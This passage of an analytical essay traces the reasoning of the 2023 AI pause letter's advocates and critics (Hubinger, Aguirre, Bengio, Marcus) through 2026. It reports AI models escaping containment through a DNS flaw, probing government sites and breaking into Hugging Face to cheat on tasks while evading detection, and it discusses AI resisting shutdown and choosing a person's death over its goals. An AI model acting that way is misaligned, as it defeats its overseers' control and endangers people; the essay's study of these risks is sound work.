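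While models are weak, capability evaluations provide nearly all the evidence of safety a company needs, because a model that cannot seize control is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Once a model might be able to seize control, the company also needs a safety evaluation, and Hubinger wanted every company to state openly in its policy that none existed yet. Governments would turn the voluntary policies into law. A company that reached the dangerous level would then have to show that it understood its model well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims, or stop scaling until it could.

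He also had political reasons. Companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might agree now to strict conditions that only affect later models. A rule that applies only to dangerous abilities gives regulators a definite harm to point to, and people who doubt that language models will ever acquire such abilities lose nothing by accepting it. He argued that once 80 percent of companies have committed to safety standards, governments can easily deal with the rest.

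### Aguirre's reply

Aguirre wrote that the important things about a pause are that it actually happens and that nobody lifts it without an "affirmative demonstration" that the risk is gone. He objected to the presumption in talk of responsible scaling that any pause will be temporary. He thought developers might reach a point where they did not know how to make the next generation of systems safe, that they might be there already, and that making those systems safe might not even be possible.

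Aguirre also distrusted leaving a company to pause until it believes things are safe, because it would still face competition that pushes it not to pause, and then to resume as soon as it can. If limits come from outside, he argued, the developer should have to show outside organisations that scaling is safe before it proceeds. He wrote that this is "what the FLI pause letter asks for."

That is a stricter request than most readers would have found in the letter. The wording allows for it, but a pause stated in months sounds temporary, and a signatory could easily have missed that Aguirre's version might never end.

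Aguirre and Hubinger both wanted binding rules, and wanted developers to prove the safety of any model that might be able to take over. They disagreed about less capable models. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with ten times as much computation as GPT-4 required, and there is some danger that nobody has foreseen, so nobody tests for it. Hubinger's plan would let the laboratory go ahead because its model has failed no test, while Aguirre's rule would make it wait because nobody has shown that the danger is absent.

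Hubinger's complaint about policy was only partly fair to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Three weeks before his post, FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) had proposed registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. A government can accept or reject proposals like these. But the licences were for deployment (release to users), while the pause letter was about training. FLI also did not specify what would count as proof, so Hubinger's complaint was fair on that point, although his own plan had the same gap.

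In that September statement, Aguirre said that the letter "wasn't just a warning", because it had also proposed policies.

Hubinger's plan has not fared well either. Early in 2025 a reader reviewing his post wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the next level of danger. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan, but the reviewer doubted that lasting regulation would come in time.

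### The anniversary essay

On 22 March 2024 Aguirre wrote that FLI had called the training runs giant experiments because the people who build these systems do not know what abilities or risks the next generation will have. He criticised even the companies that take safety seriously for experimenting until the results become "manifestly dangerous" and only then considering a pause. He compared this to a driver waiting to brake until the front wheels are over the edge of a cliff.

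This is a weakness in any plan that relies on testing finished models. Testing after training is early enough if the danger comes from what users might do with a model, because the company can decide not to release it. But it is too late if the model can do damage during the test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

Aguirre wrote that developers know only that the next generation's capabilities and risks will be greater, "and perhaps much greater". The risks he listed were misinformation, automation that leaves millions without economic power, terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power. He also warned that an accident like the 1979 Three Mile Island meltdown, which he said effectively ended the growth of American nuclear energy, would do the same to AI.

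So Aguirre denied predicting a particular danger but predicted that each generation of AI systems would be riskier than the last. That prediction has held up so far. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities under OpenAI's own safety framework. But no one can tell from Aguirre's prediction which generation will be too risky to build.

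### The burden-of-proof argument

Aguirre never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the comment and the essay together suggest this one:

1. Before training a much larger model, nobody knows what it will be able to do.
2. Such a model might cause, or help people to cause, harm that nobody can undo.
3. Anyone who wants to expose the public to such a risk should first show independent judges that it is safe.
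4. No developer has shown this for a model larger than the best existing ones.
5. Therefore no developer should train a larger model until someone has shown it.

Aguirre could believe all of the premises and still expect GPT-5 to be harmless, because none of them is a claim that harm is likely. In that respect, his denial is consistent with his argument.

However, the second premise holds only if the risk is above some minimum. Suppose a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as waiting six months for the benefits of a new model. If waiting removes all of the danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. If waiting removes only a hundredth of the danger, the chance has to be above 1 in 100. A person can therefore support a pause while thinking that the next model will almost certainly do no harm, but they need some view of how large the risk is and how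 much a pause would reduce it. When Amodei later complained that nobody could have used the time well in 2023, he was disputing how much a pause would have reduced the risk.

#### Why GPT-4?

The argument supports drawing the line at the best existing model, which in March 2023 was GPT-4. Millions of people had used GPT-4 or something weaker, but nobody had experience with anything more powerful.

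But this argument, like those about the race and oversight, would have justified a halt at GPT-3 just as well. To explain why FLI acted in 2023, Aguirre would have to add that the risk had recently become large enough to matter, or that GPT-4 had made people willing to listen. The first is the kind of judgement about danger that his comment plays down. A limit set by experience with existing systems also moves whenever someone exceeds it. If one laboratory ignores the pause and its larger model proves harmless, the others can claim that the limit is now higher.

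#### Can any developer meet the standard?

A developer could perhaps show that larger systems are safe by taking small steps. It could train a slightly larger model, show that it lacks dangerous abilities, and then take another small step. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a pause of roughly this kind in *We're not ready*, also in October 2023. The pause would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and begin again before the risk rose above that level. He thought this sequence could plausibly last for decades. Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies, so not all supporters of those policies wanted a weaker standard than Aguirre's.

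No developer could have met the standard in 2023 for a model that might be able to take over, because nobody had a reliable safety evaluation. The situation in 2026 was better but still not good. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the sort that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, and said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI thus comes close to accepting Aguirre's burden of proof, but admits that nobody can yet fully meet it.

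One reader of Hubinger's post thought that asking for definite tests too early could do harm, because people would use the measurements they had in place of the ones they needed. In neuroscience, the reader said, researchers record reaction times while changing the number of green blocks on a screen and call the result attention, although they still do not know what attention is. Hubinger replied that he asked for definite tests only where they existed and said plainly where they did not. A developer trying to meet Aguirre's standard has the same problem, since under pressure to show that its model is safe, it will be tempted to show whatever is easiest to measure.

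#### Can any outcome count against it?

Evidence could count against the argument, even though it looks unfalsifiable because a harmless release contradicts none of its premises. A reliable way to predict new abilities would undermine the first premise, and the third would look less reasonable if delay caused serious harm, for example by holding up medical treatments.

A long run of harmless models should also be some evidence that the next one will be harmless, and anyone who expects it to resemble earlier models should worry less with each release. Aguirre can answer that the next model will be more powerful, so the record of weaker ones is a poor guide. That is a fair answer after one or two releases, but if he gives it every time, no record could reassure him. He did not say how many harmless generations, or what kind of evidence from them, would change his mind.

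### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter than the 2023 letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It drops the letter's six-month period and its comparison with GPT-4.

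Hubinger had wanted pause advocates to say when a pause should end. The new appeal sets two conditions for that, neither of which is a test a company could run. The second, public support, is separate from safety, because the public might refuse a system that every scientist thought was safe. Aguirre defended that condition at the launch, saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," as Harrison Dupré reported in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*.

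FLI also released a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That claim counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64 percent is a better measure of support for FLI's position.

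The new line is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's earlier argument. If developers cannot know what the next generation will be able to do, they cannot be sure beforehand whether a training run will produce superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone might then take effect only when developers are about to build it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi avoids this problem by reading the ban as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Someone would then have to estimate that chance for each large training run, which again requires tests and thresholds.

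The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. The appeal's preamble defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's press release uses "most", a threshold that a system could reach much sooner.

#### Who signed

More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed at the launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The count was almost 65,000 by the end of the month and later reached 71,390, more than twice the pause letter's total. That figure includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

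Several prominent signatories of the 2023 letter signed again: Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. So did Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, whom FLI listed among the AI company executives in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Musk did not sign, and Harrison Dupré also noted the absence of Altman, Amodei and Sacks. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign and that none had. He contrasted this with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed. In signing that statement they had only agreed that a danger exists, whereas this appeal would have committed them to stop short of what several of them were trying to build.

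The new request also won over people who had stayed away in 2023. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, explains why a couple who fund work on existential risk signed after holding back from earlier appeals for a pause. They had come to believe that any good future required both avoiding that risk and slowing and reversing global warming. Thezvi had refused to sign the pause letter but had been glad it existed, and now said he had been wrong to be glad. He wrote that people had used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about future AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

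#### What critics said

Dean Ball, who later signed the 2026 statement on pacing AI, called the 2025 appeal counterproductive and silly. He argued that any practical version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Preventing superintelligence everywhere would take some global authority, and he feared how that authority might use its power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the appeal a "Stop AI" letter.

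Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice. Another supporter pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a centralised power.

Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if FLI had asked for a permanent ban. He was worried by the condition that superintelligence must first be proven safe, because he did not see how research could continue under it. This is a serious problem for the burden-of-proof argument in general, because developers have to produce evidence about a system they are not allowed to build. They can study weaker systems, but Aguirre's first premise is that weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones. Thezvi, who supported the appeal, doubted that anyone could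 prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might be able to agree on that, though they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A company that paused alone

OpenAI's actions in 2026 tested Aguirre's claim about competition. On 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August, it had postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

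Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories at an OpenAI staff meeting earlier in September, though agreement looked difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promised to work for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It then stopped because of its own models, without waiting for an agreement.

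Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traces the escape to a flaw involving DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. The experimental models had exploited the flaw to reach outside services.

Aguirre thought competition would push a company not to pause at all, but OpenAI paused twice. He also thought it would push a company to resume quickly. The 11-day pause was short, about a sixteenth as long as the one FLI had asked for in 2023, but this is weak evidence of competitive pressure because closing the hole may have taken only 11 days.

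When OpenAI resumed, it had published its guidelines on safety cases only three days earlier and was still working on the framework for applying them. Its repairs were mainly to containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November, frontier training ran without live internet access, the strongest models continually tested the barriers around them, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are sensible precautions against another escape, but they do not show how a model would behave if it got out, which Hubinger's missing safety evaluation was supposed to establish.

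The timing of OpenAI's announcement also supports Aguirre, who had wanted a developer to convince outside organisations before it continued. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The public therefore had no chance to examine the company's reasons before training resumed.

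Astra's history is better evidence of commercial pressure than the length of the September halt. By 11 September, less than a month after warning about Astra's cyberattack abilities, OpenAI had put it on the market. Siddiqui reported that demand had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons to think Astra was ready, but it also had a great deal of money to lose by waiting.

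## Yoshua Bengio: misuse, concentrated power and an unexpected acceleration

Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the letter's text and signed it, named several dangers, whereas Aguirre denied that FLI had a particular one in mind. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind GPT-4. In April 2023 he answered questions on his blog about signing the letter, and he explained himself more fully than any other leading signatory did that spring. He wrote mostly about what people might do with AI and much less about what AI might do by itself.

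### His reasons in April 2023

Asked whether the letter was too alarmist, Bengio replied that it did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, "which would be technically wrong". He said people were likely to use such tools and their descendants in "very dangerous" ways in the coming years, either out of malice or because they did not understand the consequences.

His denial covers only GPT-4, which was already on the market. The letter was about more powerful systems, and he wrote that nobody could guarantee that dangerous autonomous AI would not appear among them "in the foreseeable future". He considered this a longer-term risk that was harder to predict than political disinformation, and he wanted researchers to study both.

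Bengio thought AI had crossed a threshold because machines could now pass for people in conversation, which was the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Someone could use that ability to manipulate voters. He also expected more powerful tools to concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he considered a danger to democracy, international security and competitive markets.

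In Tegmark's version of the race argument, every company goes faster than it would like. Bengio added that the race also affects which company leads, because since ChatGPT "the less cautious players have a competitive advantage" and can get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that would put everyone on the same footing. If he was right about the advantage, a six-month halt would remove it only for those six months, which may be why he wrote more about regulation and treaties than about the pause.

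Bengio also explained why he wanted a halt in 2023 in particular, which the race and oversight arguments do not explain. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. His case for stopping at GPT-4 therefore depended on how fast he judged progress to be, and it would have looked much weaker if progress had soon stalled.

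Bengio did not expect the companies to agree. Asked whether the letter would convince them, he wrote that "the hope is slim" but that a discussion involving the whole of society was worth starting. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, quotes him saying at a press conference after the letter's release that six months was "not going to be enough" to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere." Tegmark said something similar about his own expectations only in September, when he already knew the result. Bengio's answer shows that someone FLI had consulted doubted from the start that the companies would pause, though it cannot show what Tegmark privately thought in March.

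He was also asked why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He answered that he did not agree with much of what had been written under the name of long-termism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He thought that people should weigh long-term risks by their probability, that these risks become more uncertain the further ahead one looks, and that harm to people alive now, such as from discrimination and military drones, is more tangible. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that FLI had passed over existing harms in favour of speculative ones is therefore a fairer criticism of the letter than of Bengio's reasons for signing it.

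### Loss of control, from May to August 2023

Less than six weeks after the letter came out, Bengio's emphasis had changed. On 7 May he published *AI Scientists*, a post about AI systems that might escape human control. He argued that a system with a goal may come to resist being turned off, because that would stop it from reaching the goal, and that its interests then clash with ours. He suggested a ban on powerful autonomous systems that act in the world "unless proven safe". No successor to GPT-4 had appeared, so he wasn't revising his explanation to fit a later model's behaviour.

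In June, in Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he broke the danger into four statements and invited experts to put a probability on each, assuming that society and its laws do not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will order it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
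- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D), where the middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives A and B 50 percent each, C 20 percent and D 90 percent. The middle part comes to 60 percent, so even though this person expects our defences to hold nine times out of ten, the risk of catastrophe is still 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3 percent. A few harmless releases would hardly change that estimate, because it covers a whole decade and a kind of AI that does not exist when the decade begins.

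In the formula, deliberate misuse (B) and loss of control (C) are two routes to the same disaster. Bengio noted that if a thousand times fewer people could use such a system, the risk would fall by almost the same factor, which helps explain why he later asked for licences.

On 25 July 2023, Bengio asked a subcommittee of the US Senate for permanent controls on AI and for conditions that developers would have to meet. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) describes three ways in which AI could do great harm: people could use it as a weapon, it could fail by accident, or people could lose control of it, which he thought might happen "in as little as a few years". He recommended licences for people and companies with access to very capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, independent audits, and criminal penalties for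 developing systems with dangerous capabilities. He also wanted strict rules or bans for advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. He did not recommend a pause of a fixed length, although he had signed a request for one four months earlier.

#### The dates he gave

Before ChatGPT, Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In June he estimated with 95 percent confidence that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In July he told the Senate that human-level AI was plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades". In an essay of 12 August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he again gave 5 to 20 years, but for human-level AI and with 90 percent confidence.

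In August, Bengio estimated with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. If he split the remaining 10 percent evenly between earlier and later dates, he thought there was about a 5 percent chance of it arriving before August 2028. GPT-5, the next major model after GPT-4, came out in August 2025. By his figures, it was very unlikely to match people across the board, let alone overpower them. The figures do not cover misuse, for which he thought much weaker systems would be enough.

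### From the six-month mark to the Security Council

When the proposed six months ended in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute collected statements from prominent signatories. Bengio wrote that there had been "a groundswell of alarm" about unregulated AI development and that this was "the correct reaction". He praised governments for their openness and urged them to act swiftly. He did not complain that the laboratories had ignored the letter, perhaps because he had had little hope that they would listen. That month he also told Time magazine that the situation "looks desperate for humanity", although the most immediate danger he named was election interference.

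Two years later Bengio repeated his warning about loss of control, even though GPT-5 had just disappointed the public and Sacks had declared the doomers wrong. According to The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns again that it could lead to the end*, he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that he expected major risks within five to ten years, but thought people should feel the urgency "in case it's just three years". Three years would be 2028, also the earliest date in his 2023 estimate, so GPT-5 seems not to have changed his earliest date. However, his 2023 estimate was for when AI would reach a certain level of ability, while the 2025 one was for when the risks would arrive.

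He also said that extinction or the destruction of democracy would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance was unacceptable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, adds that Bengio cited recent experiments in which AI systems, forced to choose between giving up their goals and causing a person's death, might choose the death. He had no such experiments to cite in April 2023. As in 2023, he wanted independent third parties to check the companies' safety methods.

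In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he had launched in June 2025.

Bengio's research is on what he calls Scientist AI. Companies train today's models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people reward, and Bengio thinks both stages give a model goals nobody intended. He would instead train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If many people in its training data write that the Earth is flat, it should infer that they hold a false belief. Such a model would have no goal of bringing about a particular outcome. Companies could first use it as a guard that estimates how much harm another system's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio told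 the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he was also working on a version that could act on its own with the same guarantees. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he traced the idea back to his May 2023 post.

His optimism warrants some caution because it rests largely on his own mathematics and he leads the organisation that wants to build the system. FLI, which published the letter, is also one of LawZero's funders, so his later remarks are not entirely independent of it. Goldman notes that few researchers concerned with catastrophic risk share his confidence. One reader of the Wiblin interview imagined a Scientist AI estimating that a plan for building superintelligence had an 88.5 percent chance of ending in disaster. The reader thought a few sensible people would drop the plan, many others would never ask the AI, and some would go ahead for fear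 that someone more reckless would get there first. Bengio accepts that a technical solution is not enough and wants countries to agree to develop AI safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others.

Scientist AI gives a slowdown a definite purpose. Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, and Bengio's recollection partly supports it. Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier "I had no notion of how we could fix the problem". But in April 2023 he wanted the time mainly for laws and public debate, which did not require a technical solution.

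In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million. A week later Bengio told the UN Security Council that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". Aguirre had demanded nearly the same in 2023. Bengio also told the Council not to accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race "is the product of choices". This was harsher on the companies than his account in April 2023, when he described competition as a pressure that rewarded the careless. He still believed the pressure was real, though, and said that the companies could slow down but that nobody should count on them to do so.

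Bengio was still worried about the race, despite his hope for the research. In an October article for Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked employees of the leading laboratories to consider quitting. He wrote that "we need to slow down" and that he had "never been more confident" that a path to controllable AI existed, but that he and others like him lacked time and people.

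### Did his reasons for signing change?

The August 2023 essay is the best evidence, because Bengio wrote it within months of signing. He wrote that he had realised language models had absorbed much knowledge about people and society that bad actors "could one day" exploit, with catastrophic results for democracy, public safety and national security. He then described reading more about AI safety and concluding that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". This agrees with his April post. He signed mainly because of misuse, and loss of control became more important to him over the following months.

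In 2026, Bengio gave a simpler account. He wrote in Transformer that when ChatGPT came out, he realised the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems "that we still don't know how to control", and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. He told Wiblin that before then he had been "hiding behind the belief" that such dangers were far off, and that love for his children had made him stop. These later accounts are about his change of career, not his signature, but someone who read only these would probably assume he signed because he feared losing control of AI.

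He still raises most of the themes of his first post, as some of his early and late statements show. The early ones are from the April post, except the remark about zero risk, which he made to Time. The late ones are from his article for Transformer, his conversation with Wiblin, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

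| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | "laws take time to be passed" (April) | "Society needs time" (September) |
| Concentrated power | "a danger to democracy" (April) | "probably even more likely" than loss of control (April) |
| Autonomous AI | of GPT-4, "technically wrong" (April) | "losing control" (September) |
| Acceptable risk | "I can't bring them to zero" (September) | "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" (October) |
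| Outlook | "fundamentally optimistic" (April) | "racing towards huge dangers" (November) |

His views on time and concentrated power have hardly changed. By April 2026 he even thought that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. His statements about autonomous AI, made three years apart, do not conflict because they are about different systems.

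Bengio's view of acceptable risk did change. In April 2023 he wanted people to weigh each risk by its size and probability, and in September he told Time that cutting the chance of bad outcomes by a factor of ten would be worthwhile. His October 2026 statement, taken literally, would rule out any AI with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, including his own. He presumably meant that companies have no right to impose such a risk on everyone else, which is closer to his earlier statements.

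So Bengio's later emphasis on loss of control adds to his original explanation without replacing it. But it cannot explain why he signed, because loss of control was a minor part of the reasons he gave at the time.

### "A few years"

Even so, people who listened to Bengio in 2023 had good reason to think he expected a catastrophe soon. He told the Senate there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away". According to a summary of his October 2023 article in Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio*, AI with superhuman abilities could emerge "within the next few years", and immediate action is needed to protect "our very existence". But a month before the Senate hearing, his 95 percent range had left at most a 5 percent chance of superhuman AI arriving in less than five years. Unless "a few years" meant five or more, both warnings sounded more alarming than his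 own estimate supported.

In the August essay, he replied that scientists and decision-makers need different standards. A scientist should not claim more than the evidence supports, he argued, but nobody has experience with machines more capable than people, so there are no statistics about what is safe, and society cannot wait for irreversible damage before it acts. He borrowed an example from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down, but his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. In his testimony, Bengio also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off.

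This is a good defence of acting on a 10 percent risk. But the example favours his case, because the chain reaction turned out to be possible, and people remember few of the 10 percent worries that came to nothing. The defence also applies only to what he said could happen. In April 2023 he had called harm from misuse likely in the coming years, and uncertainty does not excuse that prediction if it fails. It is hard to judge because he did not say how much harm he expected. On elections, he told Time only that meddling "could happen by the next U.S. election". In January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, which was certainly meddling but nowhere near a catastrophe.

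His warning about loss of control has held up better. The Hugging Face attack came in July 2026, three years after he told the Senate that people might lose control of AI in as little as a few years. He had described a system that resists being turned off so that it can reach its goal. The attack was somewhat different. By his account to the Security Council, the agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He told AFP that people like him had been expecting this "for a long time". In August 2023 he wrote that he had previously regarded such dangers as relevant only in a distant future, so in his case "a long time" meant since about the spring of that year.

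## Gary Marcus: signing while doubting that the models were close to general intelligence

Bengio signed the pause letter because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, signed while insisting that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence. He had argued for years that large language models were unreliable and would not lead to AGI. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, he wrote in an essay that deep learning was hitting a wall (Lovely, 2026, *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*). He withdrew none of this when he signed, so he cannot have done so because he expected GPT-5 to be superintelligent.

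### Two posts about the letter

Marcus announced his signature in a short blog post as soon as the letter was public. He wrote that he had "no hand in drafting it" and saw problems with it. He asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had published no details of the model's design or training data. FLI later suggested measuring training computation, which answered the first question but not the second. Marcus supported the spirit of the letter, which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits, a much milder request than FLI's.

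The letter drew criticism from almost every side, and Marcus replied in *The Open Letter Controversy*. He asked people to judge the letter by its content rather than its sponsor. He thought the real news was that unlikely allies had signed it together, such as Bengio and himself, who had debated heatedly in 2019. Many signatories, he wrote, worried at least as much about short-term harm as about long-term risk. He said most critics had offered no alternative, and he considered doing nothing the most foolish option. He pointed out that the letter did not call for a ban on AI or on GPT-4, only for "a brief pause on one very specific project".

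Two details in this reply are wrong. Marcus wrote that he and Bengio had nothing to do with FLI, but FLI had consulted Bengio about the text. He also referred to "one very specific project", but the letter applied to every laboratory. The phrase fits the earlier draft better, since that draft named GPT-5. Like the letter's critics, Marcus seems to have read it as a request to hold back OpenAI's next model.

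When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, Marcus declined to sign it, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not very concerned about extinction for the time being because the scenarios were "not that concrete". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement but not the pause letter.

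### Dangerous because unreliable

The fullest account of his reasons dates from the day before the letter's planned release. Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, wrote that his immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning systems that are unreliable but that companies deploy widely and connect to the outside world. Together with what he told a radio interviewer the following week, his argument comes to this:

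1. Language models make things up and behave unpredictably, and nobody knows how to prevent it.
2. The damage a system can do depends more on what it has access to than on how intelligent it is.
3. Companies are rapidly giving these systems more users and more access.
4. Hardly any rules say who is liable for the results.
5. So the damage can grow even if the models become no more intelligent.

He supported the second premise by saying that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. For the third, he cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

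Deployment matters so much because harmful mistakes add up with use. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model makes one harmful mistake per million uses. At 10,000 uses a day, that is one mistake every 100 days, and at a billion uses a day it is 1,000 mistakes daily. If the next model is twice as reliable but people use it three times as much, mistakes still rise by half.

This argument works well for accidents. It applies less directly to misuse, which worried Marcus at least as much. A propagandist does not care whether a text is true, so a model that makes things up is good enough. Marcus repeated this point in a later dispute with the journalist Casey Newton, writing in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that it is a false dichotomy to think that a stupid AI cannot be dangerous. But in March 2023 he also imagined terrorists using language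 models in ways that led to nuclear war or to the release of pathogens worse than covid-19. Anyone planning such an attack would want accurate advice, and a mediocre model is a poor source of it. His worst scenarios therefore required more capable models than the rest of his argument did.

Marcus did not claim these scenarios were likely. "We have no earthly idea," he wrote, and he said the 1 percent figure he had mentioned on Twitter was only a thought experiment. He was sure only that the probability was above zero.

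FLI's letter asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace people, but Marcus's argument doesn't depend on such minds. He saw no immediate prospect of computers rapidly improving themselves, though he thought society should treat current models as a dress rehearsal for systems that would be harder to control. His views fit best with the letter's question about propaganda, its proposals on liability, and its request to make existing systems more accurate and reliable.

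Before the letter came out, a colleague asked Marcus whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Afterwards he accepted the criticism that it was "hypey", but he didn't think this weakened the case for reining in the systems that companies were already releasing. One of his readers told him that his association with FLI had obscured the nuance of his position.

A harder problem with Marcus's signature is that his argument is about the use of existing systems, while the letter asked for a pause in training new ones. A six-month pause would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 running with all their faults. Kapoor and Narayanan had similar worries and opposed the letter partly for this reason. So did Bender, who called its language "unhinged AI hype" in a statement to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), although she agreed with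 some of the policies it proposed.

In an interview for the same programme, within a week or so of signing, Marcus said the idea was to "take a little time", because society had not yet worked out what rules it needed. He did not know whether the companies would agree to a pause, but they all said they wanted regulation, and he hoped for an international system instead of hundreds of different national laws. This is the oversight argument, in which the pause is mainly a way to get rules.

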